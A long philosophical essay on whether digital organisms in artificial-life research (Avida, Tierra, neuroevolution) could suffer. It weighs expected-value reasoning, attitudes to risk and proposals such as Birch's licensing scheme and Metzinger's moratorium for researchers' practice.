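The objection to fanaticism doesn't apply equally to all small probabilities, such as one in a hundred, one in a million and one in 10¹⁵. The largest run had 226 million organisms alive for about ten minutes. Suppose that, if they are sentient, they are in agony throughout and each counts for a millionth as much as a human.

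| Probability of sentience | Expected suffering, in one person's agony | Runs needed to equal one person in agony for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 minutes | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.14 seconds | 4,400 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | One seven-billionth of a second | 4.4 trillion |

Giving weight to a one in a hundred chance of serious harm isn't fanatical. People who ignore such chances often make the kind of mistake Wilkinson describes.

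A probability of one in a million is harder to judge. Most people think it sensible to wear a seat belt on a short car trip, even though the chance of dying on that trip is lower than one in a million. But a driver takes thousands of trips, and the risks add up over a lifetime. Repeating an Avida run doesn't raise the chance that its programs feel anything, so ignoring that chance isn't the same mistake as driving without a seat belt. Still, a threshold of one in 100 million or one in a billion would not exclude a one-in-a-million chance.

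At one in 10¹⁵, expected value reasoning gives the same practical answer as discounting, because the run's expected suffering is so small that sparing its organisms would not be worth a second of a researcher's time. Fanaticism becomes an issue only if the stakes are large enough to make up for the tiny probability, and present populations are far too small for that. The objection has more force against claims about vast future populations, particularly if someone asks people to give up a great deal for them now.

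### Bacteria, thermostats and atoms

If large numbers can make up for a low probability of sentience, the argument applies to bacteria and atoms as well as digital organisms. Tomasik's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, published on Reducing Suffering, gives rough figures of 10¹⁰ humans, 10¹⁹ insects and 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, and 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. Bacteria would together matter more than humanity if each had an expected moral weight above 10⁻²⁰ of a human's. For hydrogen atoms, the threshold is 10⁻⁷⁰.

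By this measure, digital organisms are a minor case. The 226 million in the largest run would matter as much as the world's bacteria only if each had more than 10²¹ times a bacterium's expected weight. That is hard to believe, because a bacterium keeps itself alive and responds to its surroundings, which an Avida program barely does. A threshold that excludes bacteria would probably also exclude Avida programs, though an evolved controller with internal feedback might be above it. Many people would conclude that an argument that gives priority to bacteria, and then to atoms, must have a false premise.

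Tomasik was sceptical at first but came to accept that fundamental physics might contain most of the world's suffering. He extends to physics his view that sentience has no sharp boundary. At a very abstract level, the same description fits a hand withdrawing from a hot stove and two protons repelling each other. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that if thermostats have experiences, experience is probably everywhere. In practice, Tomasik might keep some concern for animals even if calculations put most suffering in physics.

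Tomasik also argues that either the smallest things or the largest should dominate. He thinks a plot of total suffering against size will probably peak at one end, since a peak in the middle requires a more complicated curve. But total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by their average expected weight, and as beings get smaller, the number usually rises while the weight falls, so the product can easily peak in between. In the earlier comparison, insects outweighed the more numerous nematodes when weight was proportional to neuron count.

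The result for atoms depends on a number that nobody can estimate. If an atom's expected weight is 10⁻⁶⁰ of a human's, atoms together matter 10 billion times as much as humanity. If it is 10⁻⁸⁰, they matter a ten-billionth as much. No evidence could distinguish the two, so this is a good case for Clatterbuck's kind of rounding down.

Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees with Tomasik that common sense is a poor guide and that we can't rule out suffering in bacteria or simple physical processes. But Vinding thinks there are also reasons to doubt that suffering is so widespread. One reason for doubt is that general anaesthesia removes pain while leaving a brain's atoms in place and most of its cells working. This suggests that human pain depends on a particular kind of organisation, which an atom doesn't have, although it can't show that an atom feels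 nothing of its own.

The earlier point about panpsychism applies here too. A computer's atoms exist whether or not it runs Avida, so any suffering they have simply by existing makes no difference to the decision to run it. People may also have no duty to help beings they don't know how to help, but Sebo warns that even a little power or knowledge puts such beings back into the calculation. Tomasik thinks a future civilisation might change how much suffering physics contains, in which case physics could account for almost all of our expected impact. Bacteria are harder to set aside, because medicine, sewage treatment and farming already affect them in enormous numbers.

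A person who accepts fanaticism can't stop at atoms either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness leads to "infinity obsession". If a large enough finite payoff at any tiny probability beats a sure thing, so must an infinite payoff at the same probability. For suffering, this means that even the smallest chance of infinite suffering outweighs any finite amount. Moral uncertainty doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who handles it by maximising expected value becomes reckless after giving any credence to a reckless theory. A consistent fanatic would therefore worry very little about Avida and a great deal about remote possibilities of infinite suffering.

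## Attitudes to risk when sentience is uncertain

Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent between saving one life for certain and a one in ten chance of saving ten. Many people are risk-averse and would rather save the one life, without thinking that the other ten matter less or rounding their chance down to zero. A person like this can accept every number in the formula E = N × p × s × w and still refuse to act on the total. But one form of risk aversion strengthens the argument about digital organisms.

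Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities, distinguishes three attitudes to risk: aversion to the worst outcome, to making no difference, and to acting on unknown probabilities. *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (Clatterbuck and Fischer 2024), published in *Ethics*, addresses the same problem.

### The shrimp example

Clatterbuck's main example uses invented numbers. One project would raise the value of 100 million farmed shrimp lives from −0.01 to 0 each. Another, at a similar cost, would raise the value of 1,000 human lives from 10 to 50 each. The people are certainly sentient, and the shrimp have a 0.1 probability of being sentient.

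| Option | Total value if shrimp are sentient | Total value if they are not | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |

Helping the shrimp has the highest expected value, and would at any probability of sentience above 0.04. A hierarchical view could reverse this by weighting human welfare more than two and a half times as heavily as shrimp welfare, but Clatterbuck finds such weights hard to justify and weights all welfare equally.

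### Aversion to the worst outcome

The last column uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's working example of the function squares the probability. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 has an expected value of $50. Its risk-weighted value is −$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25, so a person with this attitude declines the bet.

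For the option of helping humans, the worst outcome is −950,000, and there is a 0.9 chance of doing a million units better:

−950,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = −140,000

The shrimp project now leads by 150,000 units instead of 60,000, and would still come first if the probability of sentience were just over 0.02. The person is trying to avoid the world in which 100 million animals suffer, and so acts as if that world were more likely.

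With the squared function, the bad case gets a weight of

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

At p = 0.1 the weight is 0.19, and at one in a million it is just under two in a million. The weight is never more than double the probability, so for digital organisms this attitude changes the estimate much less than the uncertainty about p does. A steeper function would change it more, but would give odd results in other choices. Someone using the tenth power would give a one in a million chance about ten times its usual weight, but would also refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss unless the prize was more than $102,300.

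Even the doubling depends on how outcomes in which the programs suffer rank among all possible outcomes. The squared function gives double weight to the very worst outcomes, normal weight to those in the middle and almost none to the best. If the programs' suffering were comparatively small and unrelated to how bad everything else is, these weights would roughly average out to ordinary expected value. But worlds in which Avida programs suffer are probably among the worse ones, since insects and much other software would probably suffer there too.

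Clatterbuck concedes that risk weights may be as unconstrained as the hierarchical weights they are meant to replace. One reader of Clatterbuck's post also found it awkward to adjust the probabilities, since a cautious person cares about how bad the outcomes are. In reply, Clatterbuck pointed to a theory by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson that gives worse outcomes more weight.

It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the view that people who choose for others should follow the others' attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise be cautious. An 80-instruction program has no attitude to risk, so this view seems to favour caution on its behalf. But the people or animals who would otherwise get the money have a claim to caution too. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*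 (2026) points out that if AI systems feel nothing, the resources spent on them could have protected beings who do.

### Aversion to making no difference

Clatterbuck imagines Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, and that their numbers make up for the low probability. A critic could object that Jane is 99% sure she wasted the money, when the malnutrition programme would certainly have helped someone.

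Difference-making risk aversion expresses this worry. For each way the world might be, the person calculates how much better or worse an action makes things than doing nothing would, then gives extra weight to the cases where the action achieves least. Helping the shrimp gains a million units with probability 0.1, an expected gain of 100,000, while helping the humans gains 40,000 for certain. Squaring the probability lowers the shrimp project's value to 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so helping the humans ranks higher.

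The reversal is sensitive to the probability of shrimp sentience. The two projects tie if that probability is 0.2, and Rethink Priorities' rough estimate averages 0.426, which puts the shrimp project at about 180,000. Clatterbuck also considers a project for a million chickens, each with a 0.9 probability of sentience, whose lives would improve from −1 to 1. This project beats the other two under every rule Clatterbuck calculates. The squared function for difference-making gives it 0.9² × 2,000,000 = 1.62 million, though Clatterbuck's table has 810,000.

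Large numbers strengthen a case much less when the probability is far lower. McAuliffe's *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) compares a project for wild marine arthropods, such as krill, with one for farmed shrimp. The krill project has a one in 10,000 chance of helping 10¹⁶ animals, while the shrimp project would certainly help 230 billion, each by one unit. The krill project has about four times the expected value of the shrimp project, but squaring its probability reduces its value to about 1/2,300 of the shrimp project's.

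If a program has a one in a million chance of sentience, squaring that probability gives one in a trillion. The next table uses the largest wafer-scale run again and assumes, as before, that each of its 226 million organisms has a millionth of a human's moral weight and would be in agony for the full ten minutes.

| Attitude to risk | Weight given to the programs' suffering | One run, in one person's agony | Runs needed to equal one person in agony for ten minutes |
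|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 in 1 million | 0.14 seconds | 4,400 |
| Averse to the worst outcome | Nearly 2 in 1 million | 0.27 seconds | 2,200 |
| Averse to making no difference | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.14 millionths of a second | 4.4 billion |

Someone with the third attitude has almost no reason to devote resources to these programs, but would have more reason to consider evolved controllers. If a controller has a one in a thousand probability of sentience, it gets 1,000 times the program's weight under expected value and a million times its weight under the squared rule.

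Spreading money across different digital organisms would do little to raise the chance of making a difference. Clatterbuck's character Shane won't fund shrimp alone at a 10% probability of sentience, but would divide the money among shrimp and four kinds of insect, believing that this raises the chance of making a difference to 50%. The chance would be 41% if each kind's sentience were independent of the others', and only 10% if the animals were either all sentient or all not. Digital organisms are close to the second case, because the sentience of every design depends on the same few theories.

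### Whose difference is it?

The main objection to difference-making risk aversion is that it puts the agent before the beings affected. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves and colleagues (2024) argue that true benevolence is a desire that the world be better, and that wanting to be the one who improves it can lead to different choices. In particular, difference-making risk aversion violates stochastic dominance.

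In an example along their lines, a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 0 or 10 if nobody acts. Action A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 10 or 20. Action B adds 21 if the world would have been at 0 and nothing otherwise, so it ends up at 21 or 10. Each action gives a one in two chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 with B and 20 with A, so someone who cares only about how the world goes should choose B. Under the squared rule, however, A's difference is worth 10 and B's is worth 0.25 × 21 = 5.25, so a person averse to making no difference chooses A.

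Greaves and colleagues also argue that the attitude is collectively self-defeating. Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save ten lives for certain or take an independent one in two chance of saving 30. The squared rule values the gamble at 7.5 lives, so they all choose the certain option and save 100,000 people. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved close to 150,000. This objection has less force for digital organisms, because every laboratory that spares its Avida programs is betting on the same fact, that such programs are sentient.

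Clatterbuck replies that an outsider could object to Jane's donation too, so the worry isn't only about one's own role. An expected-value maximiser will accept an action that improves just one of 1,000 possible futures, if it improves that one enough. Someone else might think the number of improved futures matters in itself. This makes the attitude less self-centred but doesn't answer the coin example, in which the person prefers A even though B leaves a better spread of possible worlds.

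The squared rule also seems to discount ordinary precautions far too heavily. A comment on the forum post *discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* calculates that driving 10 km in Great Britain without a seat belt adds a one in 73 million chance of death. If a death means losing 40 years of life, the expected loss is about 17 seconds, which is worth the second it takes to buckle up. Under the squared rule, wearing the belt is worth less than a millionth of a second. Buckling up still isn't worthwhile under the rule if a lifetime of 50,000 such trips is treated as one decision, because the whole policy is worth about ten minutes and takes nearly 14 hours. A defender could choose a function that discounts small probabilities less. Clatterbuck leaves open which weights, if any, are plausible.

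### What counts as doing nothing

Measuring the difference an action makes requires a default to compare it with. The default is fairly clear for farmed shrimp, because they are already on the farms. It is less clear for digital organisms, which exist only if somebody runs them, and the choice of default can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a run would produce research worth 1 unit, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that its programs are sentient, in which case they would suffer 10 million units. The expected suffering is 10 units, so expected value favours cancelling. If not running is the default, running almost certainly makes things better by 1, with a tiny chance of making them vastly worse. The squared rule doubles the weight of that chance, so running is worth about 1 − 20 = −19, and the researcher cancels. If the run is already scheduled and counts as the default, the researcher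 instead assesses the difference that cancelling would make. Cancelling almost certainly loses 1 unit of research, and the chance that it prevents suffering now gets a weight of only one in a trillion. Cancelling is therefore worth about −1 + 0.00001, and the researcher goes ahead with the run.

The programs are the same in both calculations, so a person whose concern for them depends on whether a job is already in the queue seems to have forgotten what the concern was about. A commenter on Clatterbuck's post proposed treating each option as the default in turn. One version rules out an option only if it loses to the same rival whichever of the two is the default, and the researcher could then do either. Another version adds up how well the alternatives score against each default and picks the default that they improve on least. That favours cancelling, because running scores −19 against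 cancelling, while cancelling scores about −1 against running. The commenter hadn't worked out what else these rules would imply.

### Unknown probabilities

Clatterbuck's third attitude is ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to act on credences that reflect ignorance instead of known chances. Suppose Pat knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.5. Pat can take a sure $1 or a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails, which has an expected value of $2.50. Someone who had watched 1,000 tosses and seen heads about half the time would take the bet, but if Pat is averse to ambiguity, Pat may take the dollar.

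Anyone who estimates the probability that an Avida program feels anything is in Pat's position. Karnofsky has argued against relying on expected values in such cases, since an option can score highly just because nobody knows enough to rule out an enormous payoff. The range suggested earlier for a self-copying program, one in a trillion to one in a thousand, has this problem because its average depends almost entirely on the top end.

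Clatterbuck thinks ambiguity aversion favours either helping humans or learning more about the creatures whose sentience is uncertain, but does not model it formally. One approach is to start with a prior estimate and adjust it only as far as the evidence justifies. This is compatible with maximising expected value. For a new malaria project, the record of earlier projects can supply the prior, but no such record exists for shrimp or computer programs.

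Another approach is to assume the least favourable probability in the range, but which end is least favourable depends on the question. A cautious person would use one in a thousand to estimate how much suffering a run might add to the world, but one in a trillion to judge whether money spent on the programs will achieve anything. Aversion to ambiguity, like aversion to risk, can therefore take different forms. In a commentary on Birch's proposals for precaution, Żuradzki argues that competing forms of risk aversion should be distinguished because they support different policies.

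The case for further research is stronger. Clatterbuck recommends judging how much research is worth with a value-of-information analysis, which estimates what a person should pay for perfect knowledge of some quantity. Suppose it would cost 1 unit to spare all the programs of one design, which would suffer 100,000 units if sentient. If the probability that they are sentient is one in a million, their expected suffering is 0.1 units, so it isn't worth paying to spare them. Perfect knowledge would remove nearly all of that expected loss, so it is worth about 0.1 units. If the programs would instead suffer 10 million units, the best choice without further knowledge is to pay the 1 unit. Perfect knowledge is then worth almost 1 unit, because it would almost certainly show that the payment is unnecessary.

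Perfect knowledge of whether the programs are sentient is never worth more than the expected suffering or the cost of sparing them, whichever is smaller. That limit is very low for a single run of present organisms, though one answer would cover every later run of the same design. Someone averse to ambiguity would value the knowledge more, because they also value narrowing the range of probabilities for its own sake. Real studies would provide much less than perfect knowledge, and a study that left the top of the range at one in a thousand would hardly reduce the ambiguity.

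## What evolutionary computation researchers should do now

The final step of the argument is that research practice should change. Researchers could carry on as they are, adopt a few easy habits, submit some projects for ethical review, or give up some kinds of work until people know more. On the middle estimate, a year of Avida research contains as much expected suffering as a ten-thousandth of a second of one insect's agony, so a measure is worth taking for the programs' sake alone only if it requires very little effort or money. Digital animals that have evolved brains and damage signals may deserve more, and most of the serious proposals concern creatures at least that complex.

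### Changing nothing

The current rules for artificial life researchers don't seem to mention digital organisms. Animal-care committees regulate the treatment of vertebrates, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note, so they don't oversee programs. The International Society for Artificial Life, the field's main scholarly body, aims to support "strong, ethical Artificial Life research". Its *Code of Conduct* applies to its members and its journal's editors and reviewers, but it concerns how people treat one another. The closest it comes to the content of research is a warning against over-interpreting results to support discriminatory assumptions. ALIFE 2026's *ALife Conference AI Policy*, which governs the society's annual conference, deals with AI tools in papers and with harassment. A funder or university ethics board could have its own rule, but none is widely known.

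Around 2003, Thiel and colleagues planned to draft ethical guidelines for the field and to study whether existing rules for biological research could apply to it. More than twenty years later, the society's code contains no such guidelines. Their fallback, a "watching brief" on the field's progress, would take only a few people's time.

There is a good case for leaving things as they are. Nobody has evidence that a digital organism's life is bad on balance, so halving the number of programs may do no good.

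It is also unclear which changes would help. Letting Tierra's memory fill to 90% instead of 80% before the reaper starts killing programs would let them live longer, but nobody can say whether that would be better for them. A researcher who acts anyway may give up something valuable and make the programs worse off.

Money and attention could do far more good elsewhere. Crabs and lobsters, which many cooks still boil alive, are much more likely to be sentient than any program. On the middle estimate, if an insect has a one in ten chance of being sentient, sparing it one second of agony would prevent as much expected suffering as about 750 years of the world's Avida research contains.

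Campaigning for Avida programs could also make concern for animals less credible. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect people to give up a principle when they find its consequences absurd, so a reader who learns that concern for insects leads to concern for 80-instruction programs may give up both. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel are more hopeful, and believe that a broad view of who matters supports human rights instead of competing with them.

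These objections are strong enough to rule out measures for present organisms that require a lot of money or effort. They are weaker against measures that require almost none, or that a careful researcher would have other reasons to adopt.

### Replace, reduce, refine

Scientists who experiment on animals follow three principles that Russell and Burch published in 1959: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. Tomasik adapted these Three Rs to programs that learn from rewards. Researchers would replace these programs with algorithms that less closely resemble an agent with feelings, run fewer programs, and refine the ones they keep, for example by using rewards instead of punishments. He didn't apply the principles to evolved populations, but most of them carry over.

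**Replacement.** Researchers can answer some questions about evolution without simulating individual organisms. A biologist studying how fast a beneficial mutation spreads can often calculate the gene's frequency in each generation instead. Moreno and colleagues used stored numbers rather than self-copying programs to test methods of tracking ancestry. A researcher comparing ways to select parents can start with bit strings and move to neural controllers only if the results look promising.

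Using simpler systems instead doesn't reduce statistical power, because they need less computation and a researcher can run more of them. The drawback is that a simple model leaves out whatever its designer didn't think of. Lenski's team could not have used a model of gene frequencies to find out whether programs would evolve a complex logic operation that nobody had written.

A scientist who replaced Avida programs with fruit flies would almost certainly increase expected suffering. The possibility that a model might itself come to need protection, which worries Thiel and colleagues, is still remote for Avida.

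Researchers can reduce the number of organisms in an evolution experiment by using fewer populations, smaller populations or shorter runs. These options have different effects on the experiment's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new reward scheme makes the hardest logic operation harder to evolve. Under the original scheme, 23 of Lenski's 50 populations (46%) evolved it. Suppose the true rate under the new scheme is 20%. The table assumes that every birth has the same small chance of leading to the operation and that the researcher uses the usual 5% significance level.

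| Design, for each of the two schemes | Total births | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 populations of 3,600 programs | 5.7 billion | About 80% |
| 25 populations of 3,600 | 2.9 billion | About 50% |
| 50 populations of 1,800 | 2.9 billion | About 53% |
| 50 populations of 3,600, each stopped when the operation appears | 4.7 billion | About 80% |

Halving the number of organisms in either way leaves a reasonable experiment with only about an even chance of success. Smaller populations would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the operation builds on several simpler ones that a population has to evolve in turn. Changing the population size also changes the experiment, since small and large populations can evolve complexity by different routes.

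Early stopping saves nearly a fifth of the births without reducing statistical power, if the researcher only wants to know whether the operation evolves. But it doesn't show what would have happened afterwards, such as whether the operation spread or disappeared. The stopping rule also has to depend on what the organisms do, not on the results of statistical tests. A researcher who tests for a significant difference five times during an experiment, and stops at the first one, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Stricter thresholds at each test can fix this, but may require up to about 23% more populations to keep the same power.

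Researchers can avoid needless reruns while losing almost nothing, because running an experiment again with the same seed adds no statistical information. They can save snapshots and full records and share them so that other laboratories don't have to repeat the run. They can also look for bugs in populations of ten programs before starting a population of thousands. An occasional exact rerun is still useful for checking that the software works as described.

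An experiment can also be too small to have much chance of answering its question. Any suffering in it then serves no purpose, and somebody will probably have to repeat it. Researchers should calculate in advance how many populations the question needs and run that many, as good researchers already do to save computing time.

Tomasik considers replacing punishments with rewards the most urgent refinement, but concedes that whether a reward is positive or negative may make no difference to how it feels. The change would do nothing for most evolved organisms, because they never receive their fitness scores. Relabelling a helicopter controller's penalties as smaller bonuses, for example, would only change a number in the breeding software.

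A more promising refinement is to leave out damage signals that an experiment doesn't need. In a study of efficient walking, a researcher could limit how far the simulated joints bend, so that the creature needs no injury sensor. A study of how animals learn to protect themselves would have to keep the signal. But removing a signal can slow evolution if it was helping the population to evolve. If a gait took three times as many generations to appear without it, the experiment would create three times as many creatures.

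Tomasik also suggests not connecting learning algorithms to higher mental faculties. In neuroevolution, a researcher could forbid internal feedback when a task doesn't require memory. Some tasks do require it. For example, if a creature in a T-shaped maze has to turn towards the side that a signal indicated at the start, a controller without memory can't do better than guess.

Researchers could also end bad trials early. In the game *Creatures*, players could punish their artificial pets, and Tomasik proposes that designers limit how much the pets can endure before they faint or die. Animal researchers call a similar limit a humane endpoint. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 controllers for ten simulated seconds each and breeds from the best 20. Stopping the worst 500 after two seconds would cut the simulated time by 40%. This would rarely eliminate a future parent, but it would penalise controllers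 that start slowly. To measure that bias, the researcher could let a random 25 of the 500 continue to the end.

Only two of these refinements, leaving out damage signals and ending bad trials early, are clearly connected to possible pain. Neither applies to Avida programs or bit strings, which have no bodies to injure, so for them the Three Rs amount to ordinary good experimental design.

### What creators might owe their organisms

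Some proposals go further and identify creatures that would deserve special treatment. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss several possible grounds for moral consideration, including consciousness, sentience, cognitive abilities, behaviour and social relationships. They doubt that what a being is made of should determine whether it qualifies. They mention David Chalmers's example of a "Spock" who thinks and perceives consciously but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and who arguably still matters morally. They favour degrees of moral consideration because a few sharp categories fit the evidence badly.

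They argue that creators have special duties to their creatures because they made them vulnerable without their consent. Thiel and colleagues had raised a similar point about whole worlds. A researcher sets the mutation rate, the food supply and the manner of death, so an ethical assessment might cover how carefully the researcher designed the world as well as how they treated its inhabitants. Some theologians defend God by arguing that a rich world can't exist without some suffering, and Thiel and colleagues suggested that artificial life could test some of these arguments.

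Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend not creating AI systems when it is unclear whether they deserve moral consideration similar to a human's, a rule they call the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. An Avida run doesn't break this rule, because hardly anyone thinks an Avida program might deserve that much consideration. The special duties would apply only if the programs matter morally at all, which is still uncertain. If moral consideration can come in very small degrees, the duties might exist but be very small too.

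Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also consider whether artificial life could matter without any consciousness. People would not destroy microbes found on another planet as casually as they kill bacteria with antibiotics. Part of the reason may be scientific curiosity, but perhaps something unique, complex and remarkable also has value in itself. Some artificial organisms might one day have that value.

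This idea would change what researchers ought to do, because it supports preserving unusual organisms, whereas the argument from suffering supports running fewer. Avida researchers could easily save one copy of each interesting genome, and many already do so for scientific reasons. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel are wary of treating individuals as less valuable because they can be copied, since some people might extend that attitude to humans they consider replaceable. That worry is reasonable for creatures with minds, but less so for an Avida program, most of whose siblings are exact copies.

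### Review for complex organisms

The ethics review that Thiel and colleagues had in mind requires a way to decide which projects to review. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* gives the most detailed answer.

Birch, quoted in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's review, starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody can justify the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible took too few precautions for the size of the risk. People also have to consider precautions whenever they affect a "sentience candidate". A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.

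Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list Birch's candidates, which include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Spiders, insect larvae and nematodes are only "investigation priorities", meaning they need more research. An Avida program clearly fails the second test, because nobody knows what would count as a risk to its welfare. It would also be odd to give it a higher status than a nematode, which has a nervous system and responds to harm.

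Evolved digital creatures could eventually become sentience candidates. Birch discusses simulated robots whose controllers had 410 artificial neurons, and judges them simpler in important respects than a nematode because they couldn't learn during their lives. But he imagines creatures with brains as complex as a fruit fly's evolving for thousands of generations in a realistic world. If they began to tend their wounds, avoid places where they had been hurt and weigh danger against reward, he would treat them as sentience candidates.

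The population would never have encountered an insect, so the usual suspicion that a machine has copied such behaviour from animals or people wouldn't apply. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher hadn't selected for the behaviour, but it still wouldn't be conclusive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything.

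Birch proposes licences and a code of good practice for work that might create sentience candidates. Researchers would have to justify the project to an independent panel, publicly report any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, and disclose how many possible candidates they produced. He also thinks rules should anticipate future technology, because it will be hard to notice when a tool becomes something more. Because a licence is meant to cover even a small risk, some neuroevolution could need one long before anyone thinks its creatures are likely to feel, though an ordinary Avida run probably would not.

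A small project might face a few pages of paperwork and a delay. Review would probably have almost no effect at present, since few projects would come near the threshold. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything in Birch's framework depends on what counts as "proportionate", which he leaves to panels of citizens. They also note that someone who is mainly cautious about restricting liberty would want strong evidence of harm before limiting what researchers may do. For digital organisms, this caution may not conflict much with caution about harming them if review begins as a short disclosure, but the two would conflict if panels started to refuse permission.

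In 2014 Anders Sandberg proposed a rule only for brain emulations, which are computer models that copy a real nervous system. He suggested that people assume an emulation might have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. The rule doesn't apply to Avida programs, which copy no animal, but it could apply to some evolutionary work, such as emulating a nematode. Since the 1980s biologists have known how a nematode's 302 neurons connect, but the wiring diagram doesn't include the strengths of the connections, and an evolutionary algorithm is an obvious way to search for them.

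Some philosophers would restrict advanced digital minds to those whose experiences people can know about. They would allow a system only if engineers could, at least in principle, turn a normal human brain into it by small steps that never change how it functions. Suppose the engineers replaced neurons with chips that do the same job, and the person's experience of red became an experience of green along the way. They could then make the colour flip back and forth by switching between two neighbouring stages, while the person kept reporting no change. These philosophers find that implausible, and conclude that the finished machine would have experiences much like the person's. Its makers could then watch for the patterns that go with human suffering and prevent them.

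The proposal exempts Avida runs because it covers only serious candidates for consciousness and excludes pocket calculators and phones. But complex evolved creatures would nearly always fail its test, and nobody would be allowed to create them, because nothing steers digital evolution toward systems that engineers could reach from a human brain in small steps. Researchers would also need to know when a population was about to cross from simple to advanced, and the test doesn't show this.

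### A moratorium

The most demanding proposal comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks doing so. He fears an "explosion" of negative experience. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of the paper, explains that biological evolution caused the first such explosion when it produced complex life, and that a second might be just as hard to reverse.

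Metzinger wants researchers to refine the ban step by step as evidence accumulates, and allows that they might repeal it before 2050 or extend it beyond. On his account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states with negative value, and cannot recognise that model as a model. Researchers could therefore in principle continue their work by making sure that one of these conditions was missing. An Avida program seems to lack a model of itself in any sense that Metzinger would recognise, though a Tierran program does measure its own length.

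Whether an Avida run falls under the ban depends largely on the word "knowingly". Most researchers who run Avida don't believe they are risking the creation of consciousness, so they wouldn't be breaking the rule. Someone who had read the arguments and put the probability at one in 10,000 might be. Such a ban would restrict only the people who take the possibility seriously. Birch objects that recklessness doesn't require knowledge, since a drunk driver may sincerely believe he is driving safely.

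Birch considers drawing the boundary by type of research instead. The boundary would include research that emulates the brains of sentience candidates, evolves artificial nervous systems, or deliberately builds what a theory of consciousness describes. Avida would fall outside it because its programs have no nervous systems, but most neuroevolution would fall inside, even a 20-unit controller that balances a pole. Birch notes that such a ban would cover very simple systems but miss the large language models that people argue about. He thinks a moratorium is worth discussing but leans towards codes of practice, which would let useful research continue.

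If neuroevolution were banned, researchers who use it to control robots and aircraft and to study how brains evolve would lose decades of work. On present estimates the benefit would be tiny, even for creatures with damage signals, because so few of them exist. The strongest argument for a ban is that it would prevent much larger and more complex populations in the future. This would justify stopping people from building such populations, but researchers wouldn't need to stop running small ones now.

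*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's call for a moratorium is unsound in its present form because it rests on a category error. If the supposed error is thinking that machines could feel, the objection could lower the probability of suffering but not reduce it to zero, because theories of consciousness disagree about whether machines can feel.

### Reasons to act early

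The case for acting now depends more on future organisms than on present ones. Researchers who have never asked whether their organisms could suffer may not start asking when the organisms become complex, and by then they will have methods, software and careers that depend on not asking. Akova (2023), in *Artificially sentient beings*, argues that even a tiny probability of artificial sentience is a reason to think about it in advance, and gives the example of a one in a million chance of beings who reproduce extremely fast and have lives that are bad on balance.

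Nobody has shown that treating simple programs considerately leads to better treatment of complex ones, though it is plausible. It could also have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that fills in a welfare form for every bit string may stop taking the form seriously, even when the answer matters. If the aim is to build a good habit, it is better to use the form only for programs that might be sentient.

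Another reason to start early is that knowledge about one design applies to every later run of it. The uncertainty about Avida's expected suffering comes mostly from the probability of sentience and from moral weight, and very little from the number of organisms. More useful than the number of programs run would therefore be a report of which signals the organisms receive, whether they have memory or internal feedback, and whether any unexpected protective behaviour appeared. This might take one paragraph in a paper, and it would also help other scientists, who often can't tell from a published description what a simulated creature could sense.

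Someone averse to ambiguity will value descriptions of the organisms more than someone who only counts expected suffering. These descriptions can't settle which theory of consciousness is true, but they would let people apply a better theory to past work when one arrives.

The best reason to act early is that a threshold is easier to agree on before anyone has an interest in where it falls. A researcher who has spent three years evolving a population is likely to think that its creatures fall just short of deserving protection. Today almost no one's research depends on the answer. ISAL could now ask its members to seek an outside opinion before evolving any creature that learns during its life, has internal feedback, and receives signals of injury or hunger that can override its other behaviour. Requiring all three features would exclude Avida, bit strings, stored numbers and most small controllers.

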